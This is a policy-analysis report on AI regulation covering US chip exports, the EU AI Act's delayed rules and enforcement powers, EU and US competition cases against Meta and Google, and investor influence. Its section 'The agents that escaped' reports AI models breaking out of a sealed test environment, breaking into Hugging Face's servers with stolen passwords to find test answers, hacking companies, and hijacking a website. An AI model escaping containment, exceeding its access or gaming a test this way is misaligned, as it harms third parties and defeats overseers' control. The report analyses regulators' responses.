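Some officials believe that selling chips spreads American technology. Kessler defended the H200 rule by saying it would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". But the same administration had banned the much weaker H20 months earlier, so this belief alone does not explain the change in policy.

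Huang's access to Trump best fits the timing, because both reversals followed meetings between them. But his influence was limited. He had asked to sell China "the most competitive chips we can", and Trump did not allow sales of the best ones. Huang most likely persuaded a president who already liked deals and exports, and a less receptive president would probably have refused.

Huang kept his influence over Trump after the scandal. Trump got him his job back and said on December 4 that nothing in the testimony warranted his departure, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia's position in Congress collapsed within about five weeks, but it had been weak for some time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2 in January, according to Roll Call (2026), despite White House opposition. In 2025 the White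 House had helped Nvidia remove chip limits from the defence bill. In November 2026 it did not endorse the new limits, but it contributed its own provisions on overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

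## The EU AI Act: postponed rules and first enforcement

The European Union has passed a binding statute that covers frontier AI, something the US Congress has failed to do. The AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed one large part of the Act, six days before companies would have had to comply with it. On August 2 the European Commission gained the power to enforce another part against the developers of the most capable models.

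### Rules for models and rules for uses

The Act treats a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, separately from how it is used. Every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model acting outside human control. They must evaluate their models, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025,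 while providers of models already on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

The rules for high-risk uses depend on what an AI system does, regardless of how capable its underlying model is. One list covers systems used in areas such as hiring, education, credit, insurance and policing. Another covers AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and have a quality management system to keep it compliant.

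Most companies affected by the high-risk rules are banks, employers, manufacturers and the software firms that supply them. OpenAI or Google would have to follow the same rules if it sold a hiring tool, but its duties as a frontier developer come from the Act's rules on models.

### The fight over models, 2023 to 2025

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament wanted to add duties for what it called foundation models. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed these duties and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's few developers of large models, had lobbied for lighter rules.

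The deal reached that December made the duties binding, so the three governments lost on their main point. But most European developers at the time fell below the computing threshold for the heaviest duties. The companies' influence is hard to separate from that of governments that wanted a national champion and might have protected one without being asked.

The Act states the duties in general terms, so in 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice explaining how developers can meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

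Meta's refusal to sign the code doesn't exempt it from the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, the Commission will place more trust in companies that signed, while the others can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Meta seems to have preferred that extra scrutiny to accepting the code's reading of the law.

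### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In the summer of 2025, a group of European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral asked for a two-year pause, and several governments also wanted one. The Commission refused. In July its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters, "There is no pause" (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*). He added that the high-risk rules would apply from August 2026. In September a Commission official told members of the European Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table" (Euronews, 2025, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*).

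On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. Its proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on July 27, 2026. The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
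| Machine-readable labels on AI output, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | August 2, 2026 | No change |

The Commission had wanted the length of the delay to depend on when technical standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the first group. The final law has fixed dates, so companies keep the full delay even if the standards are ready early.

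The 16-month delay may also permanently exempt some products launched before it ends. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a hiring or credit system that goes on sale before December 2, 2027 has to meet the high-risk rules only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems that public authorities use are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

Industry also won some permanent changes. Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which will instead follow the EU's existing machinery law. The definition of "safety component" is now narrower and excludes functions that only assist users or improve performance. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this.

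Other requests failed. The trade group CCIA called for a higher computing threshold for models with systemic risk, which would have freed some developers from the heaviest duties, but lawmakers left those provisions unchanged. They also rejected two of the Commission's own proposals. One would have ended public registration for systems whose makers decide they are not high-risk after all, and the other would have made it easier to use sensitive personal data to look for bias.

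The omnibus also made the Act stricter in places. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general image tools if such output is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

Campaigners blame lobbying. By their count, 69% of the Commission's relevant meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. These figures measure access but not what the meetings achieved. Companies also have to comply with the rules, so the Commission would meet many of them anyway if it were looking for practical problems.

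The official reasons for the postponement are late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to check compliance, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A standard turns a vague duty, such as making a system accurate, into something a company can measure. Without standards, companies would have had to prove that they met requirements that were not yet fully specified.

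This explanation fits well with which rules were delayed. The delay covered the rules that needed the missing standards but not the duties on general-purpose models, which already had a code of practice. The explanation fits the timing less well, because the standards bodies had already missed their original deadline when Regnier ruled out a pause. Something else probably changed between July and November 2025. Companies also help to write these standards, so the lateness was partly within the industry's control, though that is not evidence that anyone delayed them on purpose.

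Worry about Europe's competitiveness grew during those months. In September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report had put the subject at the top of the EU's agenda, called for a pause to the high-risk rules. Concern about competitiveness also explains the permanent changes, such as taking machinery out of most of the high-risk rules, whereas late standards could justify only a delay. Much of the evidence that regulation was holding Europe back came from companies that wanted less of it, so this explanation overlaps with the campaigners'.

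US trade pressure is the least convincing explanation for the omnibus. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the United States has increasingly treated European technology law as a trade issue. But the postponed rules affect European banks and manufacturers at least as much as American companies, and the duties that matter most to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stayed on schedule.

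By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the omnibus is a mixed case. Companies got most of the delay they asked for, after officials had publicly refused it. But the delay had a respectable public reason, governments wanted it too, and the companies got nothing on frontier models beyond what the Commission had already granted.

### New powers and a small staff

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. Christoph sets out powers that it can use in sequence:

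- It can demand documents and information from a provider.
- If these are not enough, or if its scientific advisers raise an alert, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code.
- It can require a provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

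The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. If a company's only violation is refusing to hand over information or give access, the maximum is 1% or €7.5 million.

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The European Commission disagrees, and its help desk for the Act lists withdrawal and recall among the available measures. Scannell also made a point that is harder to answer, that a restriction might achieve little if people could still reach the model over the internet.

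The Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice and intends to use its formal powers where the dialogues are not sufficient. A company can also end a case by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Such commitments could produce results faster than years of litigation over a fine, but they could also be vague. Christoph expects developers to learn from the first few cases whether the Commission will accept vague commitments.

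A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned that the office's resources did not match its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

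The omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the new law, the Commission must give the office adequate staff, but only within whatever budget the EU agrees.

### The agents that escaped

The first hard case arose before the powers took effect. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had broken out of a sealed test environment. They got into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test, using stolen passwords and previously unknown software flaws they had found, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

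On July 30 Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites officials as saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission privately before they told the public. But Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", so the Commission apparently did not pass on what it knew.

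Another incident became public around the start of September. A swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other AI agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. OpenAI had sent the Commission a report, but Regnier would not say when. The date could matter because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. Regnier said that the EU had seen "many losses of control recently", according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*.

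### From information requests to a possible investigation

The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered security, safety and copyright. In an interview cited in *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

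On October 9 Virkkunen met the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, to discuss models that escape control. The experts told her that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Euronews reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

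Five days later Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's breaches. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the office had judged insufficient. In a speech in Dublin that day, Virkkunen said the office had "started enforcing these rules" but did not name the companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

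On December 4, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same position on December 6. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

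The Commission has moved much more slowly than the US government. In June the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic's new models offline three days after their release, whereas the Commission was still reading letters more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure. A formal investigation would also take time. Christoph points out that when the EU began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but issued no fines in the first year. But companies under EU investigation get a published procedure and a chance to answer, which Anthropic did not have in June.

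### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Act doesn't apply to the research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Scannell told Euronews that he thinks lawmakers never imagined an agent escaping from a test, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting the agent into service.

The Commission and people close to it have given at least three reasons why the Act might apply anyway. In September the Commission told MLex that using a model inside a company, including in tests like these, might count as placing it on the market. In October an unnamed official took a narrower view, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In December Bloomberg's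 sources suggested that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The first reason could cover a model that never leaves its developer's computers, while the second covers only models that leave. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, complained in September that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He has a point, since a developer planning its next test still can't tell which rules it must follow.

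The Commission's case is stronger than Scannell allows, for at least two reasons. The exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers presumably had planned trials in mind, but an agent inside Hugging Face's servers was in the real world. The Act also regulates development to some extent, because a company must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models.

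The case may also differ between the two models that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI released one of them, GPT-5.6, to the public on July 9, so it was already on the market when OpenAI disclosed the breach. If the attack took place after the release, the exemption would be much harder to invoke for GPT-5.6 than for the unreleased model. The effect on Europe is less disputed. OpenAI's breach affected Hugging Face customers in the EU, and the hijacked website was German.

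If a court agreed with Scannell, the Act would have a serious gap, because a frontier model can be at its most dangerous before release, while its developer is testing what it can do with the safeguards off. Lagodinsky has said that the Act would need to be updated if the exemption were read that broadly. Updating it would require another round of negotiations, which companies would also lobby to influence.

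### Access to models and pressure from Washington

The best evidence that the Act has changed how developers behave involves access to their models. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic held back Mythos. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Regnier replied that once the powers took effect in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed.

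Agence Europe reported that Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, before August. By September the agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The approaching deadline may well have contributed to Anthropic's offer, but the company also had commercial and political reasons to improve relations with European governments. The Next Web reports that it is unclear how much access ENISA has, or what would happen if its tests found a serious problem.

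In the meantime Europe depended on the companies' goodwill. It has no developer at the level of the leading American laboratories, so it needs their models to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers do. The companies need the European market, which makes a fine based on worldwide turnover a credible threat. Culpepper describes the same mutual dependence between states and banks.

Trade pressure will probably affect enforcement more than it affected the omnibus, because the Commission can decide whether to open a case and how large a fine to impose. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate law on dominant platforms, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Days before the Commission's AI Act powers took effect, researchers and campaign groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve", evidently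 fearing that it would not.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could further raise tensions with Washington, according to Bloomberg. But Trump would have a harder time presenting these cases as an attack on American business, because on October 14, the day Virkkunen spoke in Dublin, the US Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent both companies its own legal demands for documents about safety incidents.

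## Acting early against dominant platforms: Meta and Google

Competition authorities face a timing problem that writers on technology policy call the Collingridge dilemma. When a market is new, they struggle to prove that a company's conduct does harm, because nobody knows how the market would have developed without that conduct. Some years later the harm may be plain, but by then customers, data and money are concentrated in one company, and ordering it to stop won't bring back the competitors it drove out.

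Authorities have usually acted too late. The European Commission's investigations into illegal conduct last almost four years on average, according to a study for the Commission reported in Kirkwood (2026), *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*. The Commission opened its case about Google's shopping service in 2010 and decided it in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision only in 2024.

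The Commission tried to act early on AI assistants. In June 2026 it ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival assistants, about eight months after Meta announced a ban on them. Two American lawsuits, one against Google and one against Meta, each took about five years to reach a comparable ruling, and the markets had changed a great deal by then.

### Meta's ban on rival assistants

WhatsApp lets businesses connect their computer systems to the app so an airline, for example, can answer customers there. AI developers used the same service to offer chatbots. OpenAI reported that 50 million people were using ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

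On October 15, 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to ban companies whose main product on the service was a general-purpose AI assistant. An airline, for example, could still use AI to answer questions about flights. The ban applied immediately to new providers and from January 15, 2026 to existing ones, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026). From that day, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant on the app.

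Meta said that chatbots strained systems it had not designed for them, but the ban also removed every competitor of its own assistant. Frontier developers were on opposite sides, since OpenAI and Microsoft lost access along with much smaller companies such as Spain's Luzia. The Interaction Company of California, a start-up that makes the assistant Poke, complained to both the Italian and EU authorities.

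### Italy's order

Italy acted first, partly because it already had a case open. In July 2025 the Italian Competition Authority began investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp and giving it more prominence than competing services. It added the new terms to the case on November 25 and ordered Meta to suspend them on December 24, according to the authority's *A576* (2025). The order came ten weeks after Meta announced the ban and three weeks before existing chatbots would have had to leave.

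To comply, Meta exempted only phone numbers with Italy's country code from the ban, according to Reuters' *Meta to exclude Italy from rival chatbot ban on WhatsApp*. Interaction's chief executive, Marvin von Hagen, called this "deeply disappointing" and wanted Meta to suspend the policy worldwide. But the Italian authority had made findings only about effects in Italy, so Meta had no legal duty to go further.

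Brazil's authority issued its own order in January, with fines of 250,000 reais (roughly $50,000) for each day of noncompliance. Kirkwood notes that national authorities in Europe face a lower legal threshold than the Commission, which helps explain why Italy acted much faster.

### From investigation to order

The Commission opened its investigation on December 4, 2025. On February 9 it sent Meta a statement of objections, a formal document setting out its preliminary case, and announced that it intended to impose interim measures.

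Meta replied on March 2 and two days later changed its policy to let the assistants back in for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. In April the Commission sent a second set of objections, which treated the fee as having the same effect as the ban. After a hearing in May, the Commission issued its order on June 9.

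Meta had five working days to restore the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, under which the assistants paid nothing for access. It must keep those terms until the Commission reaches a final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover, or about $20 billion based on its 2025 revenue. The Commission can also add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

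The EU issued the order despite Donald Trump's complaints about its technology law. Ribera pointed out that half of the complainants were American AI companies, which makes the case hard to call protectionist. But the complainants also had money at stake, and OpenAI is a large, established company. Meta objected that the Commission was letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it, according to The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026).

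### The legal test for interim measures

The Commission's power comes from Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, which governs how it enforces competition rules. It has to show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent need to act because of the risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Kirkwood, citing the lawyer Brian Cullen, adds that the measures must also be proportionate once the Commission has balanced the interests involved.

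The European Commission (2026) found that Meta had probably dominated the European market for consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023. It also found that Meta had probably abused this position by refusing access to something it had built for other companies and previously opened to them.

The previous access matters a great deal because a company that has never let competitors use its property generally has to do so only if they can't compete without it. The law firm Steptoe (2026) explains that authorities can establish an abuse more easily when a company withdraws access it had already given. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* relies on an EU court judgment about Android Auto, Google's software for cars, to argue that Meta can't exclude rival assistants from a service it clearly designed for outside businesses.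 Steptoe nevertheless expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or just attractive to them, so lawyers disagree on how much the earlier access helps the Commission.

The Commission argued that the case was urgent because small companies could still challenge large ones in the market for assistants. If Meta gained users and data during the investigation, a ruling several years later might not undo the advantage.

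The Commission has used this power only twice since the regulation took effect. A failed attempt in 2001 probably made it cautious. That year it ordered IMS Health, a pharmaceutical data company, to license the structure of its database to competitors. The EU's General Court suspended the order within months because the legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable. The Commission later withdrew it. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests that this contributed to nearly two decades without another attempt.

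The second attempt, in 2019, went better. The Commission ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in contracts with six large customers. About a year after the formal case began, Broadcom settled by promising to suspend such arrangements for seven years. Even so, people including a practising lawyer and a Commission case manager told the Commission's reviewers that the standard of "serious and irreparable harm" was too hard to meet. The EU is now revising the regulation, and Houthoff expects the WhatsApp case to influence the outcome. If the courts uphold the order in that case, the existing power may look adequate, while overturning it would strengthen the case for reform.

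The Commission also has a newer law, the Digital Markets Act, which lists what the largest platforms must and must not do. Steptoe explains that none of these duties fits this case. For example, one requires WhatsApp to work with rival messaging services, but it doesn't cover AI assistants.

### Whether Meta complied

The deadline passed in mid-June without public confirmation that Meta had restored access. The best evidence of compliance came on July 13, when ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe after EU forces Meta to open* (2026). OpenAI did not bring it back elsewhere. Meta, a frontier developer with one of the largest lobbying budgets in the world, appears to have changed its conduct because of a government order, but only where the order applied.

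It is harder to tell whether the order helped the small companies that Ribera wanted to protect. Interaction said it was "very happy" with the decision, but promised access to WhatsApp doesn't guarantee customers. The order also leaves Meta AI built into WhatsApp, which was the Italian authority's original complaint. Users still have to look for a rival assistant and start a chat with it.

Meta appealed to the General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May (2026). The court had issued no public ruling by early December. The appeal does not automatically suspend the order.

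The Commission published its full decision on October 20. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission had rejected Meta's arguments that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban and that the fee had restored real access. The first argument is Meta's best. Most ChatGPT users reach it through its own app or website, so OpenAI would have survived without WhatsApp. The argument is much weaker for a start-up that few people have heard of, and the Commission's theory of harm depends mainly on companies like that.

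### Google's search monopoly

The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over contracts that made it the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Google paid Apple and other partners tens of billions of dollars a year for this, according to the department's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results.

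The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, its web browser. In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to order the sale and instead required Google to share some search data and search results with competitors. He also barred Google from making exclusive deals for its search engine or its Gemini AI app, though it can still pay for default placement.

Generative AI strongly influenced that ruling. ChatGPT appeared two years after the lawsuit began, and Mehta reasoned that well-funded AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any conventional search company had been for decades. He was reluctant to impose drastic remedies on a market that was already changing. Another reason he let Google keep Chrome was his finding that the company had not used the browser to impose the illegal restrictions.

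If AI was restoring competition anyway, the delay saved a court from breaking up a company for little benefit. But Google also trains frontier models, and it could use its search profits to buy a prominent place for Gemini on new phones. Mehta evidently saw that danger, because he extended the remedy to some AI products, a decision Google is contesting. *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (Dreid, 2026) reports that state enforcers likewise argue that, unless the appeals court bans Google from paying to be the default, the company can buy "tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct".

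Even the milder remedies have been slow to take effect. Mehta entered the final judgment in December 2025. It runs for six years, and most of its provisions were due to take effect after 180 days, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. At a hearing on October 30, 2026, six years into the lawsuit, Mehta expressed concern that preparations for sharing data and search results were still dragging on (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

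Both sides have appealed. Google wants the court to throw out the whole case, and argues that Apple and the browser maker Mozilla chose its search engine because it was the best. It also argues that the 2024 ruling ignored rapid innovation and competition from well-funded start-ups (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*). The Justice Department's cross-appeal focuses on payments rather than Chrome. The department argues that Mehta never properly decided whether competition could recover without a ban on the payments.

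### The FTC's case against Meta

In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, then called Facebook, to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC alleged that Facebook had bought companies that might have become serious competitors. It had examined both deals when they were announced and let them go ahead.

Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on November 18, 2025. He held that the FTC had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, not just that it had one in the past. TikTok did not exist when Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp. By the time of the trial, TikTok and YouTube were competing with Facebook and Instagram for users' attention, and once the judge counted them, Meta's market share was too small for a monopoly.

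The purchases may still have been harmful. Under Boasberg's approach, a company could suppress competition for a decade and still win if a new rival arrived before the judgment. But the FTC would also have had a difficult case in 2012, when Instagram was a small photo app with almost no revenue and nobody could be sure it would become a competitor. Problems were even harder to foresee with WhatsApp. The European Commission's case is now about whether Meta is using the app to favour its own AI assistant, an objection no regulator could have raised in 2014.

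The federal appeals court in Washington will hear arguments in both American cases in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

Neither company's political influence ended these lawsuits. The first Trump administration filed them, the Biden administration took the Google case to trial, and the second Trump administration has appealed in both, even though Meta and Google together spent about $40 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The evidence and the state of the market led judges to limit what the government could get. Lobbying seems less useful against a case already in court than against a bill or an executive order.

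### Eight months against five years

| | WhatsApp, EU | Search, US | Instagram and WhatsApp purchases, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Ban announced in October 2025 | Default deals over many years | Deals in 2012 and 2014 |
| Formal start | December 2025 | October 2020 | December 2020 |
| Main ruling | June 2026 | Remedies in September 2025 | FTC lost in November 2025 |
| Time from formal start | 6 months | Almost 5 years | Almost 5 years |
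| What the authority had to prove | A probable infringement and urgency | Illegal monopoly, at a full trial | A present monopoly, at a full trial |
| Result | Free access restored for now | Rules on conduct, no sale of Chrome | None |

The usual comparison of eight months with five years uses different starting points, Meta's announcement for the eight months and the American lawsuits for the five years. The gap is far larger when counted from the conduct itself, because the FTC's case reached judgment 13 years after the purchase of Instagram.

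The comparison also makes the Commission look better than it should, because the Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law, and its main investigation could easily take as long as the American cases did. The interim order reduces the harm of that delay to competitors, but the Commission still has to prove its case to the full standard.

Acting early also let the Commission ask for much less than the American authorities did. Ribera stressed that Meta only had to go back to what it had been doing until January. The American authorities sued later and asked courts to separate businesses that had operated together for years. Judges understandably want a great deal of proof before they order that.

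### The case against acting early

Early orders rest on incomplete evidence, so some will be wrong. In the General Court's view, the IMS Health order was wrong. A mistaken order can also do lasting damage. If Meta wins its case in 2029, it will have carried its competitors' messages for three years without the fee it wanted to charge, and may never recover the lost revenue.

Markets sometimes correct themselves, too. Few people in 2020 predicted that a chatbot would become the most serious challenge to Google in decades, or that a Chinese video app would take so much of Instagram's audience. An authority that had broken up either company early might have taken credit for competition that was coming anyway. But neither example shows that waiting is harmless. Google kept its search monopoly for years before ChatGPT appeared, and Mehta still thought remedies were necessary afterwards. For the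 market to correct WhatsApp's dominance, millions of people might have to switch messaging apps, which they rarely do because their friends would have to switch as well.

The objection about investment is more serious. Meta faced a case for closing a service it had opened voluntarily. If it had never let outside businesses onto WhatsApp, the case would have been much harder to bring. Other platforms may therefore keep new services closed, or reserve the right to charge from the beginning, which would leave start-ups with fewer ways to reach customers. The effect may be small, because the rule applies only to dominant companies and these usually gain from opening their platforms, but nobody has measured it yet.

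These objections are stronger against orders that are hard to reverse, such as a forced sale, than against orders that are easy to reverse, such as restoring last year's terms. Early intervention is therefore easiest to defend when a dominant company makes a sudden, identifiable change that an authority can temporarily undo. It is harder to defend in cases like the purchase of Instagram, where the only effective early remedy was to block the deal based on a guess about the future.

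### Does the lesson carry over to safety rules?

An interim order is attractive for AI safety because it lets the government act on a preliminary finding, for a limited time, and establish the facts later. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, which could stop work on a model for up to 45 days, roughly follow this design.

But a safety regulator would often have less evidence than the Commission did. Meta published its ban, and competitors disappeared from WhatsApp on a known date. With a frontier model, the regulator usually has to predict harm from tests, many of which the developer runs, and the harm may never have happened before. If the law demanded the same proof of likely irreparable harm that the Commission finds hard to provide in competition cases, the regulator might never be able to act in time.

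A safety law would also need to work faster than competition law. Competition erodes over months as users settle on a product, so an order after eight months could still count as early. A model could help someone attack a power grid on the day it is released. The Commerce Department moved quickly against Anthropic in June but gave the company no details to contest, while the Commission's written objections and hearing in the Meta case took six months. A safety law would need to allow orders almost as quickly as Commerce acted, with reasons given at the time and a hearing soon after.

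Waiting for the market to correct itself makes much less sense for safety. A new competitor can't undo a cyberattack the way it can take users from Google, and stronger competition may even push developers to release models sooner. Mistaken safety orders also do harm, because they keep useful models from people who need them.

Safety rules can still work when they come late, while late antitrust remedies often don't. A government willing to confront a dominant developer can require it to test its next model properly, however large it has become. But the government cannot recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded its weights. The case for acting before harm is certain is therefore much stronger when a developer is deciding whether to publish a dangerous model's weights than for most of its other decisions.

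## Investors and the stock market as a limit on regulation

Investors can shape AI policy in the same ways as developers, by lobbying, donating to campaigns and phoning officials. They also have structural power if officials treat AI companies leniently for fear that share prices will fall. This power is hard to document because nobody has to ask for anything. The best evidence comes from November 2026, when Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in value and President Trump pressed its board to reinstate the chief executive, who had just resigned.

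### How much money depends on AI

The biggest technology companies spent roughly $800 billion on data centres in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top*. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia University, projects that such investment could total $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, or about 3.6% of the US economy. That averages almost $1.3 trillion a year, well above the 2026 figure. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) gives 3.6% as the AI industry's current share of the economy, which looks like a misreading of Van Nieuwerburgh's projection.

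AI's share of economic growth depends on how much the spending rises from one year to the next, so neither number measures it. Money spent on imported chips also doesn't add to US output. AI affects growth indirectly too, because people whose shares have gone up spend more. Business Standard reports that this extra spending has sped up economic growth, although the richest tenth of families own roughly 85% of stock wealth.

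OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised $172.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 52% of the $330.9 billion that venture investors spent worldwide. That total uses figures from the accounting firm KPMG (2026), which lists $122 billion for OpenAI, $30.6 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI. KPMG's full report, *Venture Pulse* (2026), gives $30 billion for Anthropic. Most of the three companies' total came from OpenAI's record round, so 52% isn't a normal share. All other companies still raised about $158 billion, more than the entire market had raised in the previous quarter.

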